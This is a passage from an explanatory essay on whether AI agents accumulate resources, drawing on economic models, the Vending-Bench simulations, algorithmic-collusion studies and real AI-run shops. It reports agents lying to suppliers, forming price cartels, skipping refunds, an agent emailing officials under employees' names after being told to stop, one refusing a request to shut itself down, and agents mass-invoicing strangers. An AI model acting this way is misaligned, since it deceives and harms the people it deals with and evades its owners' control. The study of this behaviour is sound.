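Diversion falls when useful work becomes more profitable. It rises when a possible disaster makes the firm's profits less certain.

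In the full model, k changes with the agents' behaviour. If all agents divert more, firms have less useful capacity for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until firms are willing to employ them all. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable, which draws agents back towards useful work.

In one of Pinter's examples, if every agent halved its useful work, output would fall by about 13% and the marginal profit of useful capacity would rise by about 74%. Even if wages didn't change, that profit would rise by about 59%, because useful capacity would be scarcer. Most of the restraint here therefore comes from scarcity, and the rest comes from the fall in wages.

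The wage effect also seems likely to fade as AI replaces workers. Pinter tests this by reducing the share of tasks that need human labour from 65% to 55%. The wage effect weakens, but diversion still falls, from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because useful AI work has become more valuable. This comparison holds AI capacity fixed. If automation led firms to install more capacity, diversion might not fall.

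### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

A shared disaster reduces the firms' income but not the agents' scores. Pinter's software agent gets credit for passing a test today, even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. When all the agents divert more, a disaster becomes more likely, and firms can expect to keep less of their profit. Useful work then becomes less attractive to the agents, so they divert still more. If a disaster cut the agents' rewards in the same proportion as profits, this feedback would disappear.

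The feedback can produce two stable outcomes in the same economy, because agents who expect more diversion see profits as less safe and divert more themselves. In Pinter's example, agents divert about 3% of capacity in one outcome and about 87% in the other. A third equilibrium, near 35%, is unstable. The disaster in the example destroys 99% of output and is almost certain to happen in the worse outcome. These figures are extreme, so the example shows that two stable outcomes are possible but not that the worse one is likely.

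Pinter then lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner is too small to affect wages or the shared risk of disaster, so she ignores her effect on both. When all of them expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and both diversion and the risk of disaster increase. If there is some diversion and the risk feedback isn't too strong, a small cut by every owner at once would make people better off, but no owner has a reason to cut alone. In one worked example, the best level of capacity is about 14% below what the market installs.

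This result can reverse with two industries. Suppose makers of electronic devices install more AI capacity and produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises and the agents in software firms return to useful work. Total diversion can then fall, which means device makers may have been installing too little capacity.

Pinter also considers one controller that directs the agents of many firms, a situation like that of a thousand firms running copies of the same AI model. A large controller gains from diversion because diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, but it also loses more from a disaster because more of its firms would suffer. Bringing more firms under one controller can therefore raise or lower diversion.

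To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four large language models, three times each, to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. The models estimated how strongly agents would favour the unauthorised task, how likely a shared disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive it. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster and only one equilibrium. Pinter describes diversion as relatively low "for now".

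These figures are weak evidence. As Pinter acknowledges, the low diversion comes largely from the language models, and the shared risk adds at most about 0.13 percentage points to it. The models also generated 36 alternative scenarios, two of which imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The exercise is closer to an opinion survey than to a measurement, and the language models surveyed are among the kind of systems whose behaviour is in question.

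### Accumulation that pays for itself

In Pinter's model, the only restraint on an agent is the profit it gives up when it diverts capacity. Market discipline would therefore limit diversion that reduces profit but not accumulation that is itself profitable, although this is an inference from the model and not one of Pinter's results.

When the trading firm's agent buys computing power that raises next year's profit, the firm gives up nothing. A treacherous agent also diverts nothing while it is waiting for a chance to act against the firm, so in Pinter's terms b is zero. If useful work becomes more profitable, the agent has more reason to keep trading and the firm has more reason to buy it capacity, so market forces that would discourage a wasteful agent would help this one grow.

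The model isn't designed for such a case, because human owners decide how much capacity to install and the agent only decides how to use it. The closest it comes is an extension in which households invest part of their income in more AI capacity. In an illustrative run, a disaster that destroys 20% of income also cuts the next period's capacity by 20%. Useful capacity is then scarcer, agents divert less, and the chance of another disaster falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. As households rebuild capacity over a run of good years, diversion and risk rise again, even though each purchase makes sense to the household making it.

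### Voluntary trade and hidden risk

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans reaches a more hopeful conclusion about how AI systems would acquire resources. He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that makes paperclips enters with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only by switching on an AI that specialises in gaining power.

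The paperclip AI then faces the same problem that people face with AI. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use all the resources it could take to gain more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It will switch on a research AI, because it can withhold resources from a helper that has no power. Gans concludes that such AIs would get all their resources through voluntary trade and therefore could not make people worse off.

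Gans acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal, and leaves open whether this is possible. Thompson considers a harder case, in which an AI can control its helpers and is too strong for people to punish. Even then, a patient AI might tax people moderately so that they keep producing. In Thompson's analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor move elsewhere, and the AI cares little about the future.

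Gans's hopeful outcome raises the problem of tolerated accumulation, because there is no theft to resist and the AI is free to accumulate as much as it can buy. His result is an argument against one kind of catastrophe, but also a reason to expect the kind of growth that owners would reward.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes how that growth could do damage without any theft. A firm gives a task to an AI agent when the agent costs less than a human worker, but it checks the agent's work only when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Computing keeps getting cheaper, while checking takes experienced people's time and costs more when the consequences of a mistake take years to appear. As a result, firms can cheaply automate a growing set of tasks that they can't afford to check.

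Running an agent unchecked in these tasks can be privately rational. Suppose a yearly audit of the trading firm would cost $30 million and remove the 2% risk. The audit would save the owner an expected $10 million, so she won't buy it, although it would save other people about $200 million.

Catalini and colleagues measure the hidden risk in the whole economy as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose L is 100, s is 0.6 and τ is 0.9. Then X is 4. If the amount of AI work doubles and the verified share falls to 0.4, X rises to 12 even though the agents are no worse than before.

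In one of their examples, which closely resembles the trading firm, an AI-run hedge fund produces steady returns by taking risks that don't show up in its results. It looks brilliant until those risks ruin it. They compare it to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998.

The paper also gives reasons why checking might get worse. Experts learn by doing routine work when they are young, and firms are handing that work to machines. In the model, halving the stock of experience doubles the cost of checking. Firms may use AI to check AI instead, but the two systems may miss the same errors. These mechanisms are plausible, but their size has not been measured. Catalini and colleagues also assume that agents drift further from human intentions as the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can check, and much of the paper's warning follows from that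 assumption.

The two papers differ mainly in whether they assume voluntary trade can carry hidden harm. Gans treats trade as safe for everyone, while Catalini and colleagues allow for buyers who accept work they can't check and outsiders who bear part of the damage. An AI could fit Gans's model perfectly, never seizing anything, and still leave people worse off. The trading firm is closer to what Catalini and colleagues describe, because everyone can see its profit but very few people can see its risks.

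### Making owners bear more of the cost

The models also suggest ways to bring an owner's decision closer to society's. In Pinter's model, owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the unauthorised task less rewarding. In the numerical illustration, reducing ψ from 10 to 8 would lower diversion from 4 to 3. But more checking doesn't always make people better off, because it raises useful production and wages, which undoes part of the benefit. Pinter finds a more reliable gain when firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

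A charge on capacity could have a similar effect. In Pinter's two-industry example, charging only one industry helps or does harm depending on which industry it is. A small charge on both raised welfare in all 27 parameter combinations Pinter tried.

Catalini and colleagues propose that firms limit AI work according to how much of it people can verify. If X must stay at 4 in the example above, the fall in the verified share from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce the permitted amount of AI work from 100 to about 67. Unlike market discipline, such a limit would apply to profitable growth as well as to waste.

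Catalini and colleagues also want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters. Higher damages alone would do little, because the owner of the trading firm can't pay more than $500 million. Insurance could cover the remainder. A policy for the full $10 billion would cost at least $200 million a year at a 2% risk, and the owner would close the firm rather than pay that.

She wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily. Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have less reason to insure, because part of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on others. For the trading firm, 95% of the premium would cover such losses, so a government would have to make the insurance compulsory. The insurer would also need some way to judge what the agent was doing, because Shavell found that insurance can make people less careful when insurers can't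 observe their precautions.

Compulsory insurance would at least give the judgement about danger to an insurer, which loses money if it is wrong. But if many AI-run firms failed together, as in Pinter's shared disaster, the claims could exceed the insurer's assets. The insurer would then have the same reason as the owner to underestimate the risk.

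## Simulated businesses and markets run by AI agents

Economic models predict what an agent would do from assumptions about what it wants. In a simulation, researchers instead give a real AI model some money and a goal and record what it does. These experiments mainly provide evidence about the first two steps of the chain: whether agents use resources to get more resources, and whether ordinary commerce is enough to supply them.

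### A year with a vending machine

Much of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model manages one simulated vending machine for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It can search the internet for suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and keep notes. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. If the model misses the daily fee more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

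The model is told to maximise its profit and that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Andon Labs runs each model five or six times and publishes the average balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had the highest average in September 2026, at $15,515, and a year's run costs about $810 in computing fees. GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI, reached $14,428 for about $104 in fees, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In this simulation, an agent can therefore cover its computing fees many times over through trade alone.

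The business can't grow very far, however, because a single machine has a limited number of customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result. The thirtyfold increase from $500 is therefore weak evidence of how fast a firm could grow if it could keep reinvesting.

### Lies, cartels and unpaid refunds

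Andon Labs also reads the models' emails and reasoning. Its findings first attracted attention in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which finished with an average of $8,018. The model told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them, though it had been ordering from their competitors. According to a summary on the website Claude World, the lie won a 40% price cut. The model also avoided paying refunds and listed this among its successes at the end of the year.

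In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised its three competitors into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports.

Opus 4.7 behaved much like Opus 4.6 and earned more. Earnings then fell with Opus 4.8, which behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception of the earlier kind, though the model still fixed prices in some runs. In one case, it agreed with its rivals to raise the prices of its main drinks, then raised them by about 34%.

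Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, went back to lying to suppliers. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In a separate set of internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels. Part of the difference may also come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents, but it made more than twice as many attempts at coordination even after Andon Labs adjusted for that.

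Claude Opus 5 then set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 in the version with a single machine and no rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly attributes this result to the Arena, the competitive version, in which the model broke 11 truces with its rivals. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Opus 5 finished the Arena with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (about $3,200).

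GPT-5.6 Sol behaved hardly better in that round. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, it persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost them $1.50, and then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

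Opus 5 also tried to expand beyond the business it had been given. It sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offered them discounts for keeping their retail prices where it wanted them, and planned a second machine although its task was to run one. A human manager told to make as much money as possible might well try the same things. These actions fit the modest version of instrumental convergence, in which an agent acquires more because doing so is profitable.

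### Does misconduct pay?

It is easy to read these results as a trade-off in which the models that lie make more money. Opus 4.6 lied and did well, Opus 4.8 was more honest and did badly, and Opus 5 lied and set a record. But that is only three models from one company, and a wider comparison doesn't support the pattern. For nine models, Andon Labs has published both an average balance and an account of whether the model lied to suppliers:

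| Model | Average final balance, one machine | Lies to suppliers found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models that lied averaged about $10,700, and the three that didn't averaged about $10,900. These averages exclude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 because Andon Labs' reports give no exact balance for them, but neither has one of the ten highest scores on the leaderboard. One of them lied and the other didn't, so including them would lower both averages.

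This comparison is crude because the models differ in general ability, and those from one company probably resemble each other. "No" means only that Andon Labs found no lies, and it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

Looking at why particular models did well or badly is more informative. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty. It also earned considerably more when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning it did, probably because it then forgot less of what had happened earlier in the year. None of this has much to do with honesty. (It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and there false quotes may have made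 a difference.)

Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in the Arena and rejected it every time. It still averaged $8,094, more than the roughly $7,000 Opus 5 made against different rivals. It earned less than Opus 5 only when it ran a machine alone, where it had nobody to collude with, so refusing to collude can't explain the lower earnings. Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel in its Arena games, and it finished last.

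A single act of misconduct can still be profitable. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when it was paying $1.35 and had asked for the lower price without success. The new supplier matched the invented price. Other kinds of misconduct are worth surprisingly little. Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both sums cover the same games, ignoring refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance.

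The best test would run the same model with and without a rule against lying and compare the profits. Comparisons between different models can't separate the effect of lying from other differences in how well they run a business. But GPT-6 Astra's result does show that the highest score didn't require lying to suppliers. An owner who insisted on honesty might therefore lose no profit, in which case competition would put less pressure on her to tolerate lying than Hendrycks's example of the two instructions suggests.

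### High prices without an agreement

The cartels in the Arena were explicit. One agent emailed another and proposed a price, which would usually be illegal between real competitors. Economists have also studied whether pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating, in which case there may be no agreement to find.

A common measure compares a firm's profit with two benchmarks:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

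Here π is the firm's actual profit, π_N is its profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is its profit if the firms acted together as a monopoly. Δ is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. In that market, competing firms would charge about 1.47 times their unit cost, and a monopoly about 1.92 times. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. When one of them cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. No one had programmed them to punish price cuts. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, more than any real shop could go through.

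Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and profits and could write notes for later rounds. The copies were told to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and couldn't communicate with each other, but prices still settled above the competitive level.

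How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions reminded the model that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. With the other version, they were closer to what a monopoly would charge. The analysis suggests that the model kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. An owner could therefore unknowingly raise her prices through an innocent-looking sentence in the instructions.

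Whether simple learning programs set high prices depends on how they learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found prices well above the competitive level when a program learned only from the prices it had actually charged. When the program also calculated what other prices would have earned, prices fell close to the competitive level.

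*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends the question to financial markets. Its simulated traders have private information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade on it. A trader that trades heavily makes more money in that round, but its orders move the price and leave less profit for everyone. Without communicating, the traders learned to hold back, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

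The trading programs kept their profits high in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, the programs could tell from a price movement that one of them had traded too heavily. They learned to respond by trading heavily themselves for a time, which made restraint worthwhile for all of them. When there was a lot of random trading, they couldn't detect heavy trading from prices, but profits stayed high because of a flaw in how the programs learned. A program that tried a heavy trade and lost money through bad luck tended to abandon the strategy and never test it again. If all the programs make this mistake, they all end up trading cautiously.

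The owner of the trading firm would find this kind of profit especially easy to tolerate. Her agent would have sent no incriminating emails and made no agreement with anyone, and it might not be pursuing a plan. She would see good results, while the people trading against her firm bore the cost. To discover the cause, she would need to know how the other firms' agents traded, which she normally wouldn't.

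These simulations, though, have a few traders and simplified rules. Real markets also contain human traders and new entrants, who can profit by undercutting programs that have become too cautious.

### Work and trade under scarcity

In all of these experiments, somebody told the agents to make a profit or built a program that rewarded it. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied what happens without such an instruction. They placed six identical agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a small world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 units a day plus 0.08 per call to its underlying model, and was removed when it ran out. Agents could earn more by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also talk, vote, give each other energy and compete for the work, but nobody gave them an economic strategy.

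In a trial world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers of energy. In the twelve main worlds, which had paid work, agents made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't otherwise have covered the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients got through it. Some transfers were loans that the borrowers repaid. The contrast is suggestive, but there was only one world without work, and the agents there never needed help because they ran out of permitted model calls while they still had energy.

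The agents traded, but they earned little and did not accumulate resources. Across all twelve worlds they started with a total of 2,736 units and earned 944 more. They solved 62 of as many as 900 available puzzles. The average agent lasted about eleven days, while an agent that never worked or talked could have lasted about twelve on its initial energy.

The experiment is more informative about who gets the resources. In six of the twelve worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided who could work on which puzzle. In the other six, they held the same elections, but a random draw assigned the work. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging the Gini coefficients for access to work and energy, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount. Giving the leader real power raised this average by 0.085. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, but work also went unassigned on fewer days.

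In four further worlds, energy was still displayed but did not affect survival. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, but the agents still competed for the work, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of access to puzzles. Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain this, because the energy no longer helped them do anything. They may have been imitating people in stories about elections, since language models learn from human writing. If so, an agent might compete for resources out of habit, even when they don't serve its goal.

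The claim that the agents had no economic instructions also needs qualifying, because Zhang and Shang gave them elections, a way to send energy and, in most worlds, an instruction to survive. Removing the survival instruction in four worlds had little effect on how often the agents helped each other.

### A management that never intervened

Among these experiments, only the Arena had anything resembling an owner: a simulated management to which agents could report each other. Every report received the same automatic reply, saying that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and no action ever followed, according to TechRepublic, citing TechCrunch. Inc. Russia also says that management accepted complaints but never intervened.

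This only resembles tolerance, because Andon Labs wrote the reply in advance and no person read a complaint, weighed it against the profits and let the agent carry on. The pricing and trading experiments, and Zhang and Shang's worlds, have no owners. They can show what agents do for money or energy, but not what people who profit from the agents would do.

The Arena shows how agents respond to weak supervision. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, reasoning that the simulation might punish it. This resembles Thompson's model, in which an AI behaves well when the threat of punishment is credible. If agents behave the same way outside simulations, an owner who never checks on them would get more misconduct than one who does, and would be less likely to discover it.

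The results are harder to interpret because the models often identified their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 excused one unpaid refund on the grounds that the customers weren't real. A model that cheats in a game might be honest in a real shop. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, still doesn't dismiss the results, arguing that although people can usually tell a game from real life, nobody has yet shown that AI models can.

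Researchers could test tolerance with a fairly small change, by giving each machine a human owner who keeps part of the final balance and can read the emails or switch the agent off at any time. They could then vary how much the agent earns and how plainly its messages reveal misconduct, and see when owners stop it.

Such owners could also correct the agent instead of stopping it. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a plain instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. An owner who read the refund requests that Opus 5 left unanswered could tell it to pay them, at a cost of perhaps $100 a year, and keep the rest of the profit. That would be the sensible response to most complaints, and the agent would stay in business, treating its customers better while its balance kept growing.

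## Real shops, companies and trading accounts run by AI agents

Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents real money to do business with. The sums are small and most of the businesses are experiments, but each has an owner who can watch the agent and switch it off. These businesses are therefore the first direct evidence of whether owners stop such agents or let them continue.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

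In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, the start-up behind the vending-machine simulations, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts. It also ignored an offer of $100 for six soft drinks that cost $15 online. After an employee pointed out that almost everyone was getting the employee discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

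Anthropic and Andon Labs could have closed the shop at any time. They gave Claudius better tools instead, because they wanted to see whether an agent could run a business. Anthropic also warned that more capable AI systems might one day have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Continuing was an easy decision because the losses were small and Claudius showed no sign of that motive.

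The shop did better in its second phase, which ran on newer models. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) largely credits simple procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Even so, losing weeks became rare.

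Anthropic then added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London because employees there wanted them. Claudius still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular goods, so the expansion came from the owners' wishes rather than reinvested profit. Sales also stayed small. In one message, Cash reported $2,649 towards a target of $15,000.

Claudius could not pay for goods itself, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. People also stepped in several times, and the shop carried on after each correction. One employee stopped the agents from agreeing a price for onions months in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. Another told Claudius that it had no authority to hire a security guard, a job for which it had offered less than California's minimum wage. Claudius also announced, based on unverified votes, that an employee had been elected chief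 executive, and the project's overseers had to reinstate Cash.

Over the months, employees spent less time trying to trick the agents, and Anthropic said that having an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Petersson of Andon Labs later said the vending machine had done so well that it became a bit boring. This resembles the beginning of Hendrycks's story, in which a company stops checking an AI system that keeps performing well.

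But the employees who lost interest were customers having fun and weren't responsible for the shop. Anthropic also noticed the change and invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to try instead. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts. The agent's good record with familiar customers had been a poor guide to how it would handle new ones.

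### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells candles, games and books. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna hired two people to work in the shop.

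Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports an early loss of about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. Slashdot relays an account by an SFGate reporter who visited the shop, which says that by September only $60,000 of the budget remained and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. At that pace, about $8,000 a month, the money would run out in spring 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends.

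Lichtenberg quotes Petersson's description of such businesses as having no human "decision-makers". Other accounts suggest that Luna is less independent. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve its decisions, and an employee told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and somebody had to remind it. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, so it could take over management without much difficulty.

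Andon Labs has reasons to keep the shop open at a loss. The founders told Observer that they were not after retail profits. They expect AI-run businesses to arrive anyway and want to run one first while monitoring every interaction. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives a similar reason for its earlier vending machines: to expose safety problems before they can do widespread harm. The founders also thought an early profit unlikely but expected AI models to improve, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Barmann (2026), however, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*.

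The owner also gets benefits that don't appear in the shop's accounts. Andon Labs makes its money by testing AI models, so $8,000 a month may be a cheap research or advertising budget. Such benefits can lead an owner to keep an agent running when its profits don't justify it, but the rule that weighs a year's profit against the owner's expected loss leaves them out. The lease is another reason to keep Luna, since it commits Andon Labs to $270,000 over three years and replacing Luna would not reduce the rent.

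The café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, also opened in April 2026. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that it took in about $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-off costs. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, which says that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

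Seven months after opening, the café still wasn't profitable, although Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days and that computing fees matched or exceeded the takings on many days. According to the Vietnamese site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona had stopped ordering fresh food in the summer to avoid waste, and people who came in for lunch left again. Andon Labs is probably covering the shortfall, given how little of the budget was left in the spring.

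The Croatian site tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona couldn't use BankID, the digital identification that many Swedish services require, so people had to complete the business registration and tax filings. It also reports that the police sent back Mona's application for outdoor seating, which included a drawing of a street the agent had never seen. Labour inspectors examined the café too, and it passed, according to Lichtenberg. Such inspections concern the treatment of employees, so this one gave the state no reason to ask how much an agent should control.

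Mona wrote to officials about an alcohol licence in the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently because it expected officials to take real people more seriously. When told to stop, it promised that it would, but soon afterwards it sent another message in a different colleague's name. Andon Labs left Mona in charge even though it knew about the misconduct and knew that a plain instruction had failed to prevent it. Andon Labs had no profit to protect, so it more likely tolerated the behaviour because the harm seemed minor and the purpose of the experiment was to find such behaviour.

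Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let journalists at *Fortune* place orders with an agent called Vendo. One of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a person, and it refused. The journalist was a customer, and a business agent that any customer could shut down would be badly designed. Andon Labs could still have switched Vendo off, so the refusal doesn't show an agent resisting its owner.

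### Seven businesses without a customer

Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with AI agents, gave them less shelter. In its first trial, GPT-5.6 Sol received an existing phone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the balance fell to $250.50. The title of Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* puts the loss at $447, presumably because that figure includes computing fees.

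The agent couldn't advertise the app because websites' checks blocked automated users, and its payment cards didn't work. It sent unwanted emails and set up a campaign that paid testers to buy the product. Bottleneck Labs was impressed by its engineering, but not enough to let it run for longer.

In the second trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got a computer, a bank account with $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing, apart from $5 that one model paid itself. They spent about $360 of their money, and the company paid about $2,800 more in computing fees. Almost all of them chose to do nothing most of the time.

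Two of the agents caused most of the trouble. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them repeated offers to improve their CVs. Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to check people's software. Qwen's first email provider limited how much it could send, and a second temporarily blocked its account. It then sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered anything. Grok sent another $81 of unrequested invoices, bringing the total to $12,431.

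Email companies acted before the owner did, but they closed only one channel, and the agent found another. Bottleneck Labs halted Qwen's run when complaints arrived, cancelled all the invoices, and halted Grok as well.

All this comes from the company itself, which depends on attention and so has an interest in a dramatic story. But it has published the full records of what the agents did, and one of the job seekers complained about Grok's emails on the same public forum.

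The owner had very little to lose by stopping the agent. If a tenth of Qwen's invoices, by value, had been paid, the agent would have brought in $1,235, about three times the average computing bill for one agent. Its accounts would have looked like those of a successful young business, and a less scrupulous owner might have treated the complaints as a customer service problem. In the trial, the owner halted an agent that harmed strangers and earned nothing, which is a much easier decision than halting a profitable one.

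### Trading with real money

Trading is closer to the example of the AI-run trading firm, because an agent doesn't have to find customers. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 held in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max gained about 22% and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gained about 5%. The other four lost between about 31% and 63%. Together, the six models lost more than a quarter of the money in a little over two weeks.

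Nof1 let even the agents that lost the most money trade until the planned end. Like Andon Labs, it wanted results and publicity more than profit, so its tolerance of losses is weak evidence of how ordinary investors would respond.

The winner's gain is weak evidence of skill, too. Suppose a trader with no skill has an average return of zero, and its returns typically vary by 5% a day. Over 17 days the typical variation is

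5% × √17 ≈ 21%.

A gain of 22% is then only about one standard deviation above average. If six such traders compete independently, the chance that at least one does this well is about 60%. An earlier Grok lost nearly half its money in the first contest, but an experimental version came first in a later round on American stocks. The improvement may be due to a better model or to luck.

It would take much longer to be sure. If a skilled agent earned an average of 0.2% a day with the same daily variation, its average would stand two standard errors above zero only after

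(2 × 5 ÷ 0.2)² = 2,500 days,

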